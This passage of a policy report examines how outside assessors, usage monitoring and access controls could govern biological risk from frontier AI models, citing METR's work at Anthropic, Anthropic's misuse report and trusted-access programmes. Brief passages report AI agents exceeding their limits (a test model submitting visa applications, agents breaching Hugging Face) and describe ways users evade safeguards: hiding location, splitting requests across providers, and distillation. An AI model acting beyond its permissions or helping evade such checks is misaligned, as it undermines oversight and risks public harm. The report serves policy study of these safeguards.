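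Assigning evaluators at random is harder because only a few organisations can test frontier models for biological risk, whereas 42 audit firms were available in the first year of the Gujarat experiment. Choosing at random between two or three evaluators would not stop them from wanting to please the companies they all depend on.

The regulator in Gujarat could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. In most of the world, no regulator has similar power over a frontier model, so more truthful assessments might not lead to safer models. The experiment supports the claim that changing how auditors are paid and re-checking their work makes reports more accurate. It is weaker evidence that accurate reports alone make companies behave better.

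Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings against auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. An assessor that specialised in frontier AI would have very few clients, so losing one could ruin it. Developers could instead pay a levy into a central fund, which a regulator could use to assign and pay assessors. An assessor could then criticise one company without losing its income from the others.

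METR avoids the problem by relying on donations. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that METR accepts no money from AI companies or their employees, and that its funders include individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. But donors may lose interest, and might not pay for regular checks on every developer.

An assessor that takes no money still needs access. METR has acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. The need for access can therefore create much the same pressure that fees created in Gujarat. A central fund would not remove that pressure, but a legal right of access would.

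### Who checks for biological risk now

In 2025, Ho and Berg named four outside assessors whose biological evaluations might deserve more trust than a company's own: the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's centre (then called CAISI), SecureBio and RAND. Each is independent in some respects but limited in others.

The British and American bodies answer to governments, so companies do not control their funding or appointments. Both test models before release, with the developers' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues report that a few projects with government institutes have tried giving deeper access than most outsiders get, such as access to a model's written reasoning or a company's internal documents. Government staff may also know about threats that companies and non-profits cannot see. But the American centre is less independent of politicians than of companies.

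SecureBio writes many of the tests it runs. Its access to GPT-6.2 Astra, including versions with safeguards switched off, was better than most assessors get, and its testing led OpenAI to fix a weakness. But SecureBio had only 18 days, and the launch followed so soon afterwards that OpenAI would have had little time to deal with a more serious problem found late.

RAND's analyses had considered more than 30 language models by mid-2025, according to Ho and Berg. The UK institute's assessment, published in May 2024, covered five. Outside evaluations let readers compare models from different companies, which the companies' own reports rarely do. But they appeared less often than new models did, and some did not name the models. Without the names, a business could not use the results to choose a safer supplier, and a journalist could not ask the company about them.

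Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, but it wants them to have expertise in testing frontier models, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access to a model that an ordinary customer has. Confidential contracts governed many of the deeper evaluations, so outsiders often could not learn who had set the scope or whether the company had paid.

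### What METR could and could not report about Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows that an assessor can see a great deal that it cannot tell the public. The work concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not biology, but an assessor of biological risk could face the same restrictions.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, describes a team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, that worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true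 figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can see METR's analysis of benchmark scores, but not the estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts that METR also used.

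METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

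Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an assessor with a legal right to the information could have insisted on completing the check.

Another METR review, published two weeks earlier, had very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. A company may want to redact more when an assessor has deeper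 access, so a report without redactions may only mean that the assessor saw little.

Anthropic has since given up its veto for METR's embedded team. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's November assessment describes broader redaction rights, covering any non-public information, perhaps because the work started in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms.

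Despite these limits, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it relied on provided little evidence about overall risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In biology, a similar disagreement might be about whether a model had reached CB-2.

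METR's arrangement was better than the old system in Gujarat in some respects and worse in others:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | The plant | Random assignment | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors |
| What can the assessor see? | Pollution on days arranged in advance | The same, with unannounced re-checks by others | Internal data and staff |
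| Who sets the scope? | The state's audit rules | The state's audit rules | Anthropic could drop a planned check |
| Who receives the findings? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The public, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Can anyone compel a response? | The regulator | The regulator | Nobody on the strength of METR's findings alone |

### When publishing the evidence is itself a risk

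Publishing the details of a model's biological abilities could create an information hazard, a risk created by spreading true information. An attacker might learn from a full report which model gives the best advice, which steps it helps with most and where its safeguards are weak. This gives a company a reason for secrecy unrelated to competition. But if outsiders can't see these details, they can't check whether the company drew the right conclusion.

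Companies also leave out details that would be of little use to an attacker. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. In a trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, those with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%. Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%. If they could not, no result would have crossed the threshold. Stating the highest possible score would have cleared this up without helping anyone build a weapon.

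An assessor of biological risk may therefore face redactions made for safety, for commercial reasons or to avoid embarrassment, and a reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph can't tell which. To remedy this, the company could give a reason for each redaction and the assessor could say whether it agrees, as METR's new terms allow. The company would then need to convince at least one outside expert that a detail is dangerous.

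There are three main proposals for letting someone check the evidence without publishing all of it, and they work best together:

- Cleared assessors could see everything after background checks. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the team read it at the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.
- A confidential annex could contain the full evidence for the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator, who can act on details that the public should not see.
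- A public summary could state the scope of the assessment, its assurance level, its conclusions and as much of the reasoning as is safe.

McCaslin and colleagues' reporting checklist takes a similar approach to hazardous details.

These proposals replace trust in the company with trust in the assessor. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop good safety standards if the public has to rely on opaque judgement. Her essay is about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement, but the same worry applies to judging whether a model can replace a specialist. If only the company and the assessor see the evidence, other scientists cannot point out a mistake that both have made.

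Assessors can reduce this problem by publishing their methods without the most sensitive material, much as SecureBio did when it left the screening prompt out of the ABC-Bench paper. Other researchers could then criticise much of the method without seeing the dangerous part. A second cleared team could re-check a sample of the secret results, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and publish only how often the two teams agreed.

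### Objections to outside assessment

There may be too few people qualified to assess biological risk. A good assessor needs to understand virology, know how to get the best performance out of a model, and be trustworthy enough to handle dangerous information. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December 2026, so several may compete for the same few teams.

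Fewer assessors are needed than this might suggest. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks). Two assessments of that size a year for each of a dozen developers would occupy around 14 people full-time. Biological assessments could take longer, especially if they included laboratory trials, but the shortage seems to be of a particular kind of expert, whom governments and charities could train over a few years. Using inexperienced auditors sooner would be worse than waiting, because they would tend to approve whatever the company showed them.

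Critics also worry about capture, in which assessors become too close to the companies they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

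The point about authority is hard to dispute. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which counts against the suggestion that it cannot be critical. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But the experience in Gujarat suggests that assessors' integrity is a weak safeguard if their incentives are wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. In a field as small as AI biosecurity, strict rules on personal ties might exclude most of the people qualified to do the work, so disclosure and re-checks by a second team may be more realistic at first.

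An assessment can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous fault, and the assessor never reports a fault that isn't there. A clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 5% if the assessor has deep access and finds 80% of real faults, but only to about 17% if the assessor has poor access and finds 20% of them. The company could call its model "independently assessed" in both cases. An assurance level attached to each report would help readers tell the difference, and is probably more useful than a seal of approval like the one Virginia is studying.

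Each extra person who sees sensitive evidence could also leak it or become a target for hackers. A leak about a model's biological abilities might be irreversible. Assessors can limit the risk by telling only the researchers who need to know, using codenames for unreleased models and working on the company's own computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic. The companies already accept this kind of risk with thousands of employees, so a few carefully vetted outsiders would add fairly little.

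### Liability protection for companies that accept testing

A company may avoid testing because the results could hurt it in court. If it commissions an assessment, learns that its model is dangerous and releases the model anyway, the report becomes evidence that it knew of the danger, whereas a company that never tested can say it did not know.

SecureBio proposes protecting developers from liability if they submit their models to independent testing and address the risks it identifies. It also proposes requiring an independent biological evaluation of any model the US government buys or deploys. The purchasing rule would affect companies that want to sell to the government, while the liability protection might persuade others to have their models tested.

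Protection from liability removes a reason for companies to prevent harm, but that reason is already weak for biological attacks. In the worked example based on Shavell's model, a $50 million safeguard saved the company only $3 million in expected damages. Suppose the company also faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that would leave it with $30 billion in expected liability. Complete protection would then be worth $30 million a year, so within two years it would be worth more than the $50 million safeguard the company had to adopt to qualify.

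The benefit depends on who decides whether a company has dealt with a risk. If the company could choose a lenient assessor and then declare the problem fixed, it would gain legal protection for doing very little, and victims of an attack would lose their claim to compensation. The regulator should therefore select the assessor and confirm the repair. The protection should lapse if the company changes the model or its safeguards, and it should not cover companies that conceal evidence from the assessor.

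Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection, but mainly for the people who do the testing. Their "safe harbors" would cover researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, while ensuring that someone remains liable for harm. A similar compromise might work for developers. The law could stop claimants from using a voluntary assessment as proof of carelessness while still holding the company responsible for the harm. That would remove much of the legal risk of volunteering for an assessment, though a reluctant company would have less reason to volunteer than under full protection.

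## Monitoring how models are used

An assessor with full access to a model can establish what it could help someone do, but not whether anyone is trying to do it. Companies learn that by monitoring how people use their models. Monitoring may also reveal requests for help with work no evaluator thought to test, which can improve the next round of tests.

### From an alert to a ban

An AI company usually starts monitoring with classifiers that check requests and answers. It can then review an account's activity over time. One question about a virus reveals little about the person asking, but weeks of questions, combined with what the company knows about the user's location and institution, may reveal a project. If the project looks worrying, investigators read the conversations and look for linked accounts. They can ban the users and pass their findings to the authorities or to other AI companies.

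Anthropic narrowed the block on biology questions in Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 and explained how the classifier behind it works. Staff write rules about what to block and allow, prepare training examples that follow the rules, train the classifier on them and test it. When the classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead of Fable. The classifier blocks clearly harmful requests and dual-use research. As a safety margin, it also blocks requests that are very probably harmless but close to those categories.

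At launch, the margin in Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards covered almost all of biology, and some users' sessions stopped mid-task (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interruptions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

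The August update cut these biology "fallbacks" to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic gave no matching figure for harmful requests, saying only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Outsiders need both numbers to tell whether a classifier has become more accurate or just more lenient.

Companies do not always tell the authorities about the users they ban. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had received hundreds of questions about biological weapons and toxins since OpenAI upgraded it in summer 2025. Some answers were reportedly detailed enough for someone with a high-school education to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify investigators, according to 이's (2026) Korean article on the story, *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다*. Suspended users still have the answers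 they received and can sign up with another company.

OpenAI has since published a total for its reports to the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether any involved biology.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service has 10 million users, and 10 of them want to misuse biology. Its classifier flags 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It will flag nine malicious users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 1,100 flagged users is malicious. Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing being tested for is extremely rare, which is called the base-rate problem.

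Later stages of review can make the alarms usable. Suppose reviewers look at every flagged account, recognise 90% of the malicious users and clear 99% of the harmless ones. Investigators then do equally well with the accounts that remain:

| Stage | Malicious users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 9 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
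| Account review | About 8 | About 100 | 1 in 13 |
| Investigation | About 7 | About 1 | 7 in 8 |

Each stage also misses some of the malicious users, so nearly three of the ten go undetected. At an hour per account, the first review would take about 10,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for five people.

The table assumes that the stages make mistakes independently. In practice, the classifier, the reviewer and the investigator might all flag a virologist at a military laboratory for the same reasons, so more harmless users would probably still be under suspicion after the last stage than the table suggests. These users would also tend to be the scientists with the most legitimate need for the model.

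A better classifier helps, but not enough to replace the later stages. Cutting false alarms by 85%, as much as Anthropic reduced fallbacks, would still leave 1,500 false alarms for nine real ones. The example also counts users, whereas classifiers check messages. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of setting off at least one.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. Sending one question to a weaker model wastes a little of a harmless user's time, so a company can reasonably do it on weak evidence. A scientist might lose weeks of work to a ban, and a visit from the police could do lasting damage. A company needs much stronger evidence than a classifier can provide before it bans a user or contacts the police.

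### Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which disclosed the five biological cases, gives the most detailed public account of monitoring for biological misuse. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and espionage. The people in the biological cases were working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

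1. **Chikungunya:** The classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to enhance this mosquito-borne virus, which appeared to come from civilian researchers but involved a military institute.
2. **Bird flu:** A researcher spent weeks planning work on how the virus adapts to mammals, which could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain or help someone create one, but safeguards on the stronger models limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones.
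3. **Poxviruses:** Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application in about an hour on how these viruses evade the immune system, and the classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
4. **Venoms:** The classifier largely allowed a state-supported researcher to catalogue venom molecules and design new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs, although some of the molecules could paralyse.
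5. **Toxins:** The classifier also largely allowed a researcher to redesign toxins for a national programme with mostly medical aims, though the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports.

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. In the first, it also shared its findings with governments and the other affected AI companies. Some of the people involved returned within days, and some switched to less restricted models.

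The bird flu case is the best evidence that the safeguards helped somewhat. Anthropic estimates that its weaker models gave the researcher mainly clerical help, much less than a stronger model could have given. But this is the company's own estimate, based on reading the conversations, and nobody compared the researcher's progress with what it would have been without Claude.

The classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were trained researchers exploring new molecules. Blocking all such work would block much drug research. Anthropic concluded that in highly technical areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it cannot reliably identify what the user intends. Even the user may not know what the work is for,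 as was true of many scientists at the Soviet organisation Biopreparat. Anthropic therefore wants to combine classifiers with stored records and trusted access.

In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the users for getting around a rule that bars access from their countries. A scientist doing the same research from a permitted country would not have broken that rule. Location is easier to establish than intent, but it is a poor substitute when the concern is what someone plans to do with a toxin.

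Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Because the review started with institutions that Anthropic already considered worrying, a search of all users would probably find an even smaller share of worrying work.

The report cannot show how common biological misuse is. Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, and it describes the report's cases as not typical of misuse. It found no biological misuse of Fable or Mythos, but it released the first Fable model only in June, so Fable models were available for less than three months of the period. Nobody outside the company has published a check of how it selected or interpreted the cases.

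### How critics read the report

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked whether Anthropic had caught people building biological weapons. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told her that "it is not possible to determine" what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The headline of an Associated Press story carried by ABC News and published the same day, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons*, could easily suggest that the company had caught people building them.

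Koblentz pointed out that the pathogens in the report already cause disease in various parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military involvement is also weak evidence, because the US military funds research on infections that threaten its troops too. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and whether the country had a weapons programme, before judging whether the work was part of one.

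Koblentz said the users might have hidden their locations out of a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or simply because they were scientists who wanted the best tools available. Another expert, who asked Gounder not to name them, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as colleagues in America and Europe.

Anthropic's conclusion is closer to this view than the headlines suggest. It took the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" are associated with significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude. Koblentz's list of missing information shows why a company, which sees only the conversations, should not have to settle such a case alone.

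Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and reporting them publicly, but added that "those efforts were voluntary". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, complained in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026) that the country was counting on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

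Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence of this kind about its own platform. If so, other developers may have found similar cases and not disclosed them, or they may not have looked. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had announced two days earlier that he was resigning over safety concerns. Anthropic therefore had reasons to want to appear vigilant, although reporting that so many people had evaded its controls was not entirely good publicity.

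### Privacy and services that keep no data

To monitor how its models are used, a company examines the conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. In the worked example, reviewers would read the messages of about 10,000 harmless users to find nine malicious ones. Some of those messages would contain medical problems, unpublished research or a client's secrets. People who know that someone may read their questions might avoid asking sensitive ones, including some that would help them protect themselves.

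Companies may also draw conclusions about users. Bot Mutiny reports that, if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, OpenAI plans for ChatGPT to be more cautious with information that could be misused. OpenAI is also working to apply these stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even without such signs. This could prevent some harm, but it requires the company to estimate a person's age and state of mind from private conversations.

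Many businesses prefer "zero data retention", under which an AI company analyses prompts and answers and then discards them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. A classifier can still block a single dangerous request, but nobody can review several weeks of an account's activity. Anthropic reports that such a service hid content in the chikungunya case.

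In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be stored for 30 days. Businesses objected, and in September the company announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. A business can now keep the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still check for misuse, but alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to the technology news site The Stack.

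This should work well for a hospital or drug company worried about one of its employees, since its security staff know who works there and what they are supposed to be doing. It would work badly if the customer itself were the problem, such as a business that resold access to banned users, because that business would receive the alerts about its own wrongdoing. The arrangement therefore depends on the AI company vetting customers before letting them monitor their own use.

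Thirty days is also short compared with past investigations. Police in Oregon took about a year to prove that the salmonella outbreak was deliberate. By then, an AI company following the June rule could have deleted every relevant conversation. Keeping everything for years would help investigators but would also create a huge store of private messages that hackers could steal. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most records quickly and keep only those linked to a serious investigation.

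### Misuse that no single company can see

Nobody can monitor how someone uses an open-weight model on a private computer. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that open-weight models could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread. AI companies' classifiers would not have detected the worm, and they would not detect someone asking a downloaded model about biology.

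A company can also lose control of a capability without seeing any biological misuse. In "distillation", a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's research found that the new model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of the copied answers concern biology, and the original safeguards do not carry over. A biology classifier would be unlikely to block such requests, so companies have to look instead for signs of large-scale copying, such as thousands of coordinated accounts.

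Misuse can also be spread across several providers. Suppose each company investigates an account after three suspicious requests. Someone could make two such requests to each of three companies, six in total, and no company would investigate. Anthropic's report describes people using more than one company's models, so this is a practical problem.

Companies could see more by pooling what they know. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that involves Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (unrelated to the SAFE AI Act) for information about threats from AI agents. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre, an office where different organisations would pool intelligence. It could combine what companies see in conversations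 with what governments know about the people behind them.

But sharing also spreads mistakes. If companies exchanged the names of everyone their classifiers flagged, a harmless virologist might lose access to every leading model at once, without knowing why or whom to ask for a correction. Companies could safely share general patterns of misuse early, but they should share names only after an investigation, and give anyone named a way to appeal.

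### Proposals for incident reporting

Most recent proposals for incident reporting respond to AI agents that misbehaved rather than to people who misused a model. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website. The White House's SI Force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The SI Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents.

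GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, argues that existing rules miss too much. Its main example is a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The brief makes seven recommendations, and four of them would be especially useful for biological misuse:

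- Developers would have to report near misses as well as actual harm.
- Regulators would specify which data developers must preserve.
- A trial "safe harbor" would encourage early and candid reports.
- Developers would have to fix failures and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The safe harbour would serve much the same purpose as legal protection for companies that volunteer for testing, since companies can suffer for being honest. Anthropic attracted alarming headlines for describing what it had found, while a competitor that looked less carefully or kept quiet attracted none. GovAI's October report on the EU's AI Act also recommends procedures for monitoring biological risk after a model is released, escalating worrying findings and reporting incidents.

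The hardest part is defining a near miss in biology. If every alarm counted, the service in the worked example would send regulators about 10,000 reports on harmless users, but a rule that required proof of intent would not have covered any of Anthropic's five cases. A workable rule might require a confidential report whenever a human investigation found a serious biological concern, even without proof of the user's intent.

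Companies could also regularly publish how many accounts their classifiers flagged, how many of those human reviewers checked, and how many the company banned or referred to the police, with separate figures for each step and for biology. These figures would show whether a company was following up on flagged accounts, though not how much misuse went undetected. A sudden change could prompt a regulator to ask whether misuse had risen or the company had just changed its classifier.

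## Controlling who gets access

Monitoring can catch people only after they have started to use a model. Access controls settle beforehand who may use it and for what. They are also the main way for a developer to act on a worrying test result, because it can withhold a dangerous ability from most people and still sell the rest of the model. Six kinds of control apply at different points between a model's training and a laboratory bench:

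| Control | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for all users | Members of the public getting dangerous help from the standard version | Blocks legitimate scientists too |
| Trusted access | People with no institution or credible research purpose | Insiders and stolen accounts |
| Managed access to biological AI models | Anonymous downloads of specialised tools | Many tools are already public |
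| Limits on training data | The model learning a dangerous ability at all | Someone who has the data can train the model further |
| Protection of model weights (the parameters) | Theft of a model, which could then run without monitoring | The most capable state hackers |
| Synthesis screening | Purchases of dangerous DNA, whichever model the buyer used | Sellers that do not screen |

Two access controls would tend to miss the same attackers. For example, a post at a respected university would help an attacker pass both an AI company's vetting and a DNA seller's customer check. If each control stopped 70% of attackers, the two together would therefore stop fewer than the 91% (1 − 0.3²) expected if their mistakes were independent.

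*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes an August 2026 RAND report that recommends nine measures, including several of these. RAND also counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, presumably because an attack that doctors can contain is less worth attempting.

### Limits for everyone

Anthropic restricts Claude Fable by subject. After the August update, Fable could answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, but Anthropic still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Users gain little by lying about their purpose, because even a good purpose would not get them Fable's answers on these subjects.

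Anthropic could instead have held Fable back until it had a more precise classifier, which it says would have taken weeks or months. The broad block put biologists at a disadvantage but let everyone else use the model in the meantime.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for checking users instead of inspecting content, because it is hard to predict what a biological design will do. Its model is the rules against money laundering, which require banks to verify their customers' identities, turn away people under sanctions and watch for suspicious behaviour. The comparison is useful, but an AI company that skips such checks has usually broken only its own policy and, unlike a bank, does not have to answer to a regulator.

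### A trusted-access programme, step by step

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for the life sciences. At its launch in April 2026, only qualified customers in the United States could use it (Tarre, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026).

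OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* is a help page on how to apply for access. The applicant is an organisation or a university laboratory, so a scientist working alone has no obvious way to apply. For an organisation, someone with authority to represent it completes a verification process and describes the research and intended use. If OpenAI approves, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorises activation, and the organisation then chooses which colleagues get access. Approval for one university laboratory does not cover other departments at the same university.

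OpenAI runs a separate programme for biologists who want to use its mainline models. The form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires a research purpose that fits the mission of the applicant's institution. It also covers how the institution controls its own staff, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. OpenAI can ask for supporting documents but has to accept some answers without verifying them, and a false answer is a breach of contract.

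GPT-Rosalind has two levels of access. "Discovery" covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. "Research" is for frontier biology and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access. Customers at either level may use the model only for internal work, so they cannot build it into a product for outsiders.

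In the mainline programme, a customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Most customers also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim because their accounts were used in breach of the terms. This gives a university a strong reason to be careful, although neither a university nor an AI company could pay for the damage caused by an epidemic.

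Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 27 August. The programme replaces the usual biology safeguards with ones designed for professional research, and leaves all other safeguards in place. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. By November, life scientists could apply for access to the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

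Anthropic's 30-day storage rule applies to Mythos models by default. Some security teams are exempt until customers can keep the logs themselves, but Anthropic does not exempt the life sciences programme.

In June, GovAI recommended that companies add oversight wherever they relax a model's restrictions. OpenAI's 24-hour rule and Anthropic's stored records are examples. But OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though the Research level includes the newer model. More thorough vetting may make up for this. Still, vetting mostly happens at the start, and an approved scientist can later change jobs, fall out with an employer or lose a password. It would be safer to monitor the Research level at least as closely as Discovery.

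Some requests could stay off limits even to approved scientists. Marshall and colleagues put 249 of their 542 benchmark prompts in this category. They would make an exception for biosecurity specialists who pass additional vetting and need to test a model's remaining abilities.

Vetting cannot establish what someone intends, but it greatly reduces the number of people with access. In the monitoring example, ten of 10 million users were malicious, or one in a million. If a company approved 20,000 scientists and they were malicious at the same rate, the expected number of malicious users among them would be 0.02. If they were 50 times as likely to be malicious, the expected number would be one.

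That one person could be unusually dangerous. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, for example, would probably have passed this kind of vetting. A programme therefore needs to keep monitoring the people it has approved.

### Biological models, training data and stolen weights

Most biological AI models have no such application process. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers did not seem to be restricting access to the riskier ones. The number of tools is also growing quickly. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

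Under managed access, a developer would keep a risky model on its own servers or release it only to approved users. Google DeepMind did something similar in 2024 with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Academics had to request the parameters and could not use them commercially. A developer worried about safety could use the same mechanism, but a small university group has nobody to vet applicants. A research funder or a shared service might have to do the vetting instead.

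Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later trained the model further and gave it a modest ability of the kind the exclusion was meant to prevent. Leaving data out therefore raises the skill and effort an attacker needs, but does not make a model permanently safe.

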